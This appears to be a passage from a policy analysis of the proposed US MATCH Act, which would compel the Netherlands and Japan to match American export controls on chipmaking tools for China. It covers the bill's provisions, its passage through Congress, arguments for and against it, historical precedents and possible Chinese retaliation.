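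Japanese and Dutch export laws are another limit, since neither country has a ready way to cut off a named Chinese chipmaker from ordinary tools. Even adding types of machine to a control list took Japan about six months and the Netherlands about seven after the understanding of January 2023. The MATCH Act, as introduced, would allow five months for the much harder task of cutting off named chipmakers.

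Allied officials have heard different things from different parts of the US government. CNAS describes an executive branch that seems open to doing business with China while Congress writes bills like the MATCH Act, a split that makes the controls look negotiable. Washington also asks ASML to give up Chinese revenue while it lets Nvidia sell some advanced AI chips in China. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that when Trump met Xi in September 2026, Senate Democrats held a press conference to pressure the president over the talks. Two of the senators there, Schumer and Kim, sponsor the MATCH Act. A Dutch minister could reasonably have waited to see which side won before agreeing to match the US controls.

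### What the MATCH Act would require

Two versions of the MATCH Act appeared in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The version in the December defence bill is softer, so the details below show what the sponsors first wanted, and Congress may not enact some of them.

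Both versions ban certain tools from the whole of China, and ban nearly everything from certain Chinese companies. The country-wide ban covers at least:

- every tool, material and piece of software that already needs an American licence for any buyer in China;
- all DUV immersion scanners, including the older models;
- tools that etch and fill through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that run through stacked memory chips;
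- cryogenic etchers and cobalt deposition tools;
- the dual-purpose tools under control-list code 3B993, unless officials exempt them.

Officials would have to refuse licences for these tools, whereas now they can approve them. Much of the list reverses BIS decisions that exempted cobalt deposition tools from country-wide control in 2023 and the dual-purpose tools in December 2024.

The list is also only a minimum, because officials must add any tool unless China makes it in volume and to the standard of the world's leading product. The Senate version defines "in volume" as enough to meet 75% of demand in China and the other countries of concern. By Bernstein's estimates, Chinese toolmakers do best in polishing, where they have 39% of the Chinese market. Nearly all tools would therefore qualify for the ban, even those that fabs use only for 28 nm chips.

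The ban on buyers covers every Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, and any plant belonging to SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Hua Hong or Huawei. It also covers all Chinese toolmakers, which can still buy most parts from Japan and Europe. Finally, it covers companies under common ownership with any of these firms. That would close the gap that let Huawei's network buy tools through unlisted sister companies.

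The ban does much more than close that gap. It covers any company that has a joint venture or joint research agreement with one of the named firms. Read literally, this could include a European chipmaker that develops a product with Hua Hong. The forbidden goods include anything containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, which would cover even a modern coffee machine for SMIC. Officials would probably not enforce the law that way, but companies' lawyers would have to take the wording seriously.

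The country-wide ban exempts fabs in China that foreign companies already own, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, but it would apply to a new fab that Samsung built there after the law passed.

Servicing includes remote help, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance practice. For tools on the country-wide list, the ban would apply at any Chinese-owned fab, so ASML could not keep servicing immersion scanners at an ordinary 28 nm plant whose spare parts might reach SMIC. Most replacement laser parts would also be covered, because any part with American content is forbidden to the named companies. Whether Cymer and Gigaphoton kept delivering would probably depend more on how strictly officials enforced the law than on gaps in its wording.

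### The deadline and what follows it

The Commerce and State Departments would have to work to this timetable:

| Days after the act becomes law | What officials must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Begin talks with allied governments |
| 60 | Give Congress a list of the covered tools and plants |
| 90 | Brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives |
| 150 | Issue the new American rules and report whether allies have matched them |
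| Up to 240 | Make that report, if they have used the waiver |

If an ally has not matched the rules, the Commerce Department must claim jurisdiction over that country's tools, as the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) already allows, and forbid the sales and servicing itself. That would end the current exemption for companies shipping from the Netherlands and Japan. The department could also restrict what toolmakers do with essential American components. It could lift its restrictions once the ally adopted equivalent ones.

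The waiver can be used only once, for at most 90 days. The Defense and Energy Departments must agree to it, and officials must certify that the ally is taking concrete steps towards its own controls and explain what they have done to stop China from stockpiling in the meantime. Stockpiling is a serious concern because, at the 2024 rate of about 90 immersion scanners a year, ASML would ship about 37 to China in 150 days and 59 in 240. ASML now has less spare capacity for a rush of orders, but Chinese buyers would have strong reason to pay extra.

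### How the House and Senate versions differ

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Report on allies | One certification that all supplier countries have complied | A separate certification for each country |
| What triggers US rules on an ally | Officials can't certify that every ally has complied | Officials certify that diplomacy with that ally has failed |
| Plants that a named firm used to own | Covered | Not covered on that ground alone |
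| Expiry | After five years | None |
| Talks | Officials must consider incentives | An agreement with "positive incentives" is the best path |

The House and Senate versions differ in substance over when officials must impose the rules, although ChinaTalk considers the difference mainly one of tone. The House version requires officials to impose them unless they can certify that the allies have complied. The Senate version requires this only after officials certify that an ally has refused, that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security. Under the Senate version, an administration that wanted good relations with Beijing could keep saying that talks with The Hague were going well. It would miss the certification deadline, but it would never have to apply US rules to Dutch companies.

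The five-year limit in the House version also weakens ChinaTalk's argument that the act would make controls on tools almost permanent.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the MATCH Act on 22 April, when its sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a replacement text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). The committee approved the amended bill by 36 votes to 8, according to BillTrack50. That support was broad but not exceptional, since in the same session the committee approved one other bill by 43 to 0 and another by 25 to 19 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

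Tom's Hardware reported in *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* that one change was to drop the blanket ban on cryogenic etchers. Lam, one of the two companies that make them, had an obvious interest in this. YMTC, the most important likely Chinese customer, still could not buy them while the ban on sales to named companies remained.

### The defence bill

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one has a much better chance of passing than it would alone. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two measures on AI chips to the defence bill, and Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional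 leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might be delayed until the next year. Later that day a senior House Republican released the defence bill with the MATCH Act in it. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. As of 9 December the House had not voted, and the Senate and the president would still have to act after it did.

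McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the new version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of "several critical advanced tools" that China can now buy. The word "several" suggests a shorter list than in the April versions. If the bill keeps the 150-day deadline and the president signs it on, say, 20 December, allies would have until 19 May 2027, or until 17 August with the full waiver.

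The Trump administration has been inconsistent on export controls. It went more than a year without substantially updating the tool controls, suspended the affiliates rule as part of a trade truce, and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200. But it also ordered American toolmakers to stop some shipments to Hua Hong. The administration seems to want to keep the controls while staying free to bargain over them, which the MATCH Act would make harder.

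ChinaTalk points out that a law could also be convenient for the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thanked Congress for an earlier law, the COINS Act, because being able to refer a demand to Congress was useful in talks with China. In the 1970s, laws on Soviet trade and on arms sales to Taiwan similarly ruled out concessions that a president might otherwise have made. At this stage, Trump could stop the MATCH Act only by vetoing the whole defence bill. He vetoed one in December 2020 over other issues, and Congress overrode him.

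### The supporters' case

Supporters think tools matter more than chips because the effects last longer. CNAS notes that a smuggled AI chip breaks or becomes obsolete within a few years, while a scanner can make new chips for decades. CNAS also argues that selling and servicing foreign machines already helps China build its own, because Chinese engineers learn from them. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October that limiting sales would instead make Chinese rivals develop faster. The record so far fits Dassen's argument better for etching tools than for the scanners ASML sells.

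In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says that China "can't make their own chips" without these tools. This is exaggerated, because Chinese fabs own hundreds of scanners and would keep them. ChinaTalk argues more modestly that the act would hurt Chinese chipmaking without stopping it. It adds that the act would be fair to American toolmakers, which stopped servicing advanced Chinese fabs in 2022 on the assumption that allies would follow.

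CNAS accepts that compelling allies would harm diplomatic relations but thinks the harm is justified. It also thinks Washington should restrict its own chip exports if it wants real cooperation. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) likewise say that the United States must rally its partners. The defence bill would partly meet CNAS's condition by banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. But Nvidia could still sell the H200 there case by case, so Dutch officials could keep asking why ASML should give up more than Nvidia.

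### The European and Japanese objections

The main Dutch objection is that each country should set its own export rules. The foreign ministry told Politico that "extraterritorial measures run counter to this principle and are unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary", because of the controls and agreements already in place. Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, promised to do everything they could to stop it.

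Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage".

The claim about leakage is true only in the narrow sense that ASML seems to have followed Dutch law. In 2024 the company sold nearly $3 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that the United States had restricted, and the Americans are complaining about those apparently legal sales. European officials say the existing rules work because companies obey them, while supporters of the act object that the rules allow too much.

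Germany also has a stake because two of ASML's most important suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Zeiss warned that the act would disproportionately burden European high-tech companies and could disrupt supply chains. The Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes called it "disastrous for ASML". That seems unlikely for 2027, because customers elsewhere are waiting for machines.

The Netherlands has led the public opposition, but Japan also has a lot at stake. Tokyo Electron got more than a third of its 2024 revenue from China, and unlike ASML, it sells tools that compete with those of AMEC and Naura. If it had to leave the Chinese market, those companies could permanently take some of its customers. Japanese parts suppliers would also lose the Chinese toolmakers as customers.

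### Earlier attempts to bring allies along

Washington tried to compel its allies in 1982 and failed badly. The Reagan administration wanted to block a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe, and in June, having hardly consulted the allies, it ordered European subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to stop working on the project. European governments told the companies to carry on, and in September a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American firm to deliver its equipment despite the American ban. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

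ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act differs from the pipeline dispute because Washington has negotiated for years, and because European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, whereas tool sales matter mainly to a few companies. Europe could also build much of what Washington withheld from the pipeline, because a French company had a licence to make the American-designed turbine parts. ASML would find it harder to replace its American suppliers.

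The ban on selling EUV machines to China shows that controls can last when allies agree on them. The first Trump administration began pressing the Dutch to block the sales in 2018, and the ban has held through several changes of government in both countries. But the Dutch gave up little by agreeing. ASML had no EUV business in China to lose, since SMIC had reportedly ordered only one machine, and it could sell every machine it made elsewhere. The Dutch government also already had the legal power to block the sales.

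The controls on Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine are the closest model for the MATCH Act's method. The United States claimed jurisdiction over a wide range of foreign-made goods going to Russia but exempted countries that adopted similar controls. The EU, Britain and Japan were exempt from the start. South Korea won an exemption within about two weeks, after agreeing to its own controls. The current exemption for chipmaking tools is much more generous, because the Netherlands and Japan keep it without having to match the American rules. The MATCH Act would in effect make that exemption depend on matching controls, as it did for Russia.

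The Russian case was easier, though, because the allies were already horrified by the invasion and Russia bought well under 1% of the world's chips. Even with that much agreement, Western chips kept reaching Russia through traders in China, Hong Kong and Turkey.

In a smaller case, the United States claimed authority over ASML's older NXT:1980i scanners in October 2023, and eleven months later the Dutch government put them under its own licence requirement. US pressure thus led to a Dutch rule, but the Dutch wanted to take licensing decisions back from Washington, and Chinese purchases of these machines nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

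| Case | Did the allies share the aim? | What did they stand to lose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet pipeline, 1982 | No | Gas supplies and large contracts | Washington gave up within months |
| EUV machines, from 2018 | Largely | Almost no existing sales | The ban has lasted |
| Russia, 2022 | Yes | Little chip trade | Allies joined, but goods leaked through other countries |
| Older immersion scanners, 2023 to 2024 | Partly | Billions in sales | The Dutch took over licensing, and sales continued for a time |
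| MATCH Act | Partly | €5 billion to €7 billion a year for ASML alone | Undecided |

Foreign companies may follow American controls even if their governments don't. When the United States renewed its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply, but most large ones left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to the American market. ASML has more to lose than most of them did, because it makes light sources in California and sells machines to Intel, Micron and TSMC's plants in Arizona.

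Those customers also limit what Washington can credibly threaten. If it cut ASML off from American technology, ASML would struggle to build the EUV machines used to make Nvidia's chips. ChinaTalk asks whether the United States would go that far, and it probably would not. But ASML's directors are unlikely to risk it, so a US rule would probably end most of the company's direct sales and service to the banned fabs.

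Enforcing the rule against everyone else would be harder without Dutch and Japanese help. BIS has 25 officials overseas, and they cover exports of every kind. It would need Dutch customs officers to look for diverted parts, and Dutch prosecutors to pursue small suppliers that have no business in the United States. A government might do little to help if it believed Washington had no right to make the rule.

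### Whether ASML could do without American parts

ASML could replace some of the American components in its immersion scanners. Gigaphoton in Japan already makes lasers for these scanners, so ASML could ship one to China without a Cymer light source. ASML also makes some scanner modules in Connecticut and could move that work to Europe over several years. EUV machines would be much harder to change because Cymer developed their light source, but ASML can't sell those to China anyway.

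Under the April versions of the MATCH Act, none of this would free ASML to sell, because a scanner containing even one chip made with American tools or technology would fall under US rules.

The softer version in the defence bill could make redesign more attractive if, as McGuire's description suggests, its ban applies to American technology inside the tools. That would depend on how the law defines the technology. If a single American chip is enough to trigger the ban, redesign still wouldn't help ASML. If only important components count, ASML could start removing them, but Chinese scanners might take part of the market before it finished, and American suppliers would lose orders in the meantime. The best argument for redesign may be that it would leave ASML less exposed to the next American law, a benefit that has little to do with China.

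### What China could do to countries that comply

China has already shown the Netherlands how much harm its retaliation could do. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's main packaging plant, which is in China. Nexperia's chips are cheap and simple, but carmakers use them widely, and some, including Honda, had to cut production. In November the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control.

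Chinese restrictions on rare earths could do wider damage. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into electric motors, including the ones that position wafers inside chipmaking tools. When Beijing began requiring export licences for several rare earths and magnets in April 2025, in response to American tariffs, some car plants in Europe and Japan had to stop production within about two months. That October Beijing announced a rule, modelled on American ones, that claimed control over foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. It planned to examine exports for advanced chips and chipmaking tools case by case. It suspended the rule in November 2025 under the truce with Washington.

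If a magnet shortage held up, say, a tenth of the machines ASML sells outside China, it would delay about €3.6 billion of sales at 2026 levels. That is more than ASML would lose from the MATCH Act if it could resell two thirds of its Chinese orders. ASML could reduce the damage with stockpiles, but carmakers and other manufacturers would also be short of magnets, and they gain nothing from keeping scanners out of China.

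Japan has had longer to prepare because China held back rare earths during a territorial dispute in 2010. Japanese companies have since built up other sources but still buy most of their rare earths from China. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe retaliation if Japan tightened its controls on chipmaking tools, and that Toyota was worried about losing critical minerals.

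ASML and Tokyo Electron could also face lawsuits in China, where a 2021 law lets Chinese companies sue firms that carry out foreign sanctions against them. ASML might therefore break Chinese law by obeying American law. This is one reason an ally might prefer Washington to impose the rules. The Dutch government would be an obvious target for Beijing if it adopted them voluntarily, but if it fought the MATCH Act and lost, it could say it had no choice. Beijing might not accept that excuse, but the loud Dutch opposition makes it more believable.

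China has been careful so far partly because it still needs its suppliers. It buys photoresist from Japan and spare parts for hundreds of Dutch scanners, and it would risk losing both if it cut off magnet exports. If the MATCH Act had already stopped most of those sales, Beijing would have less to lose by retaliating.
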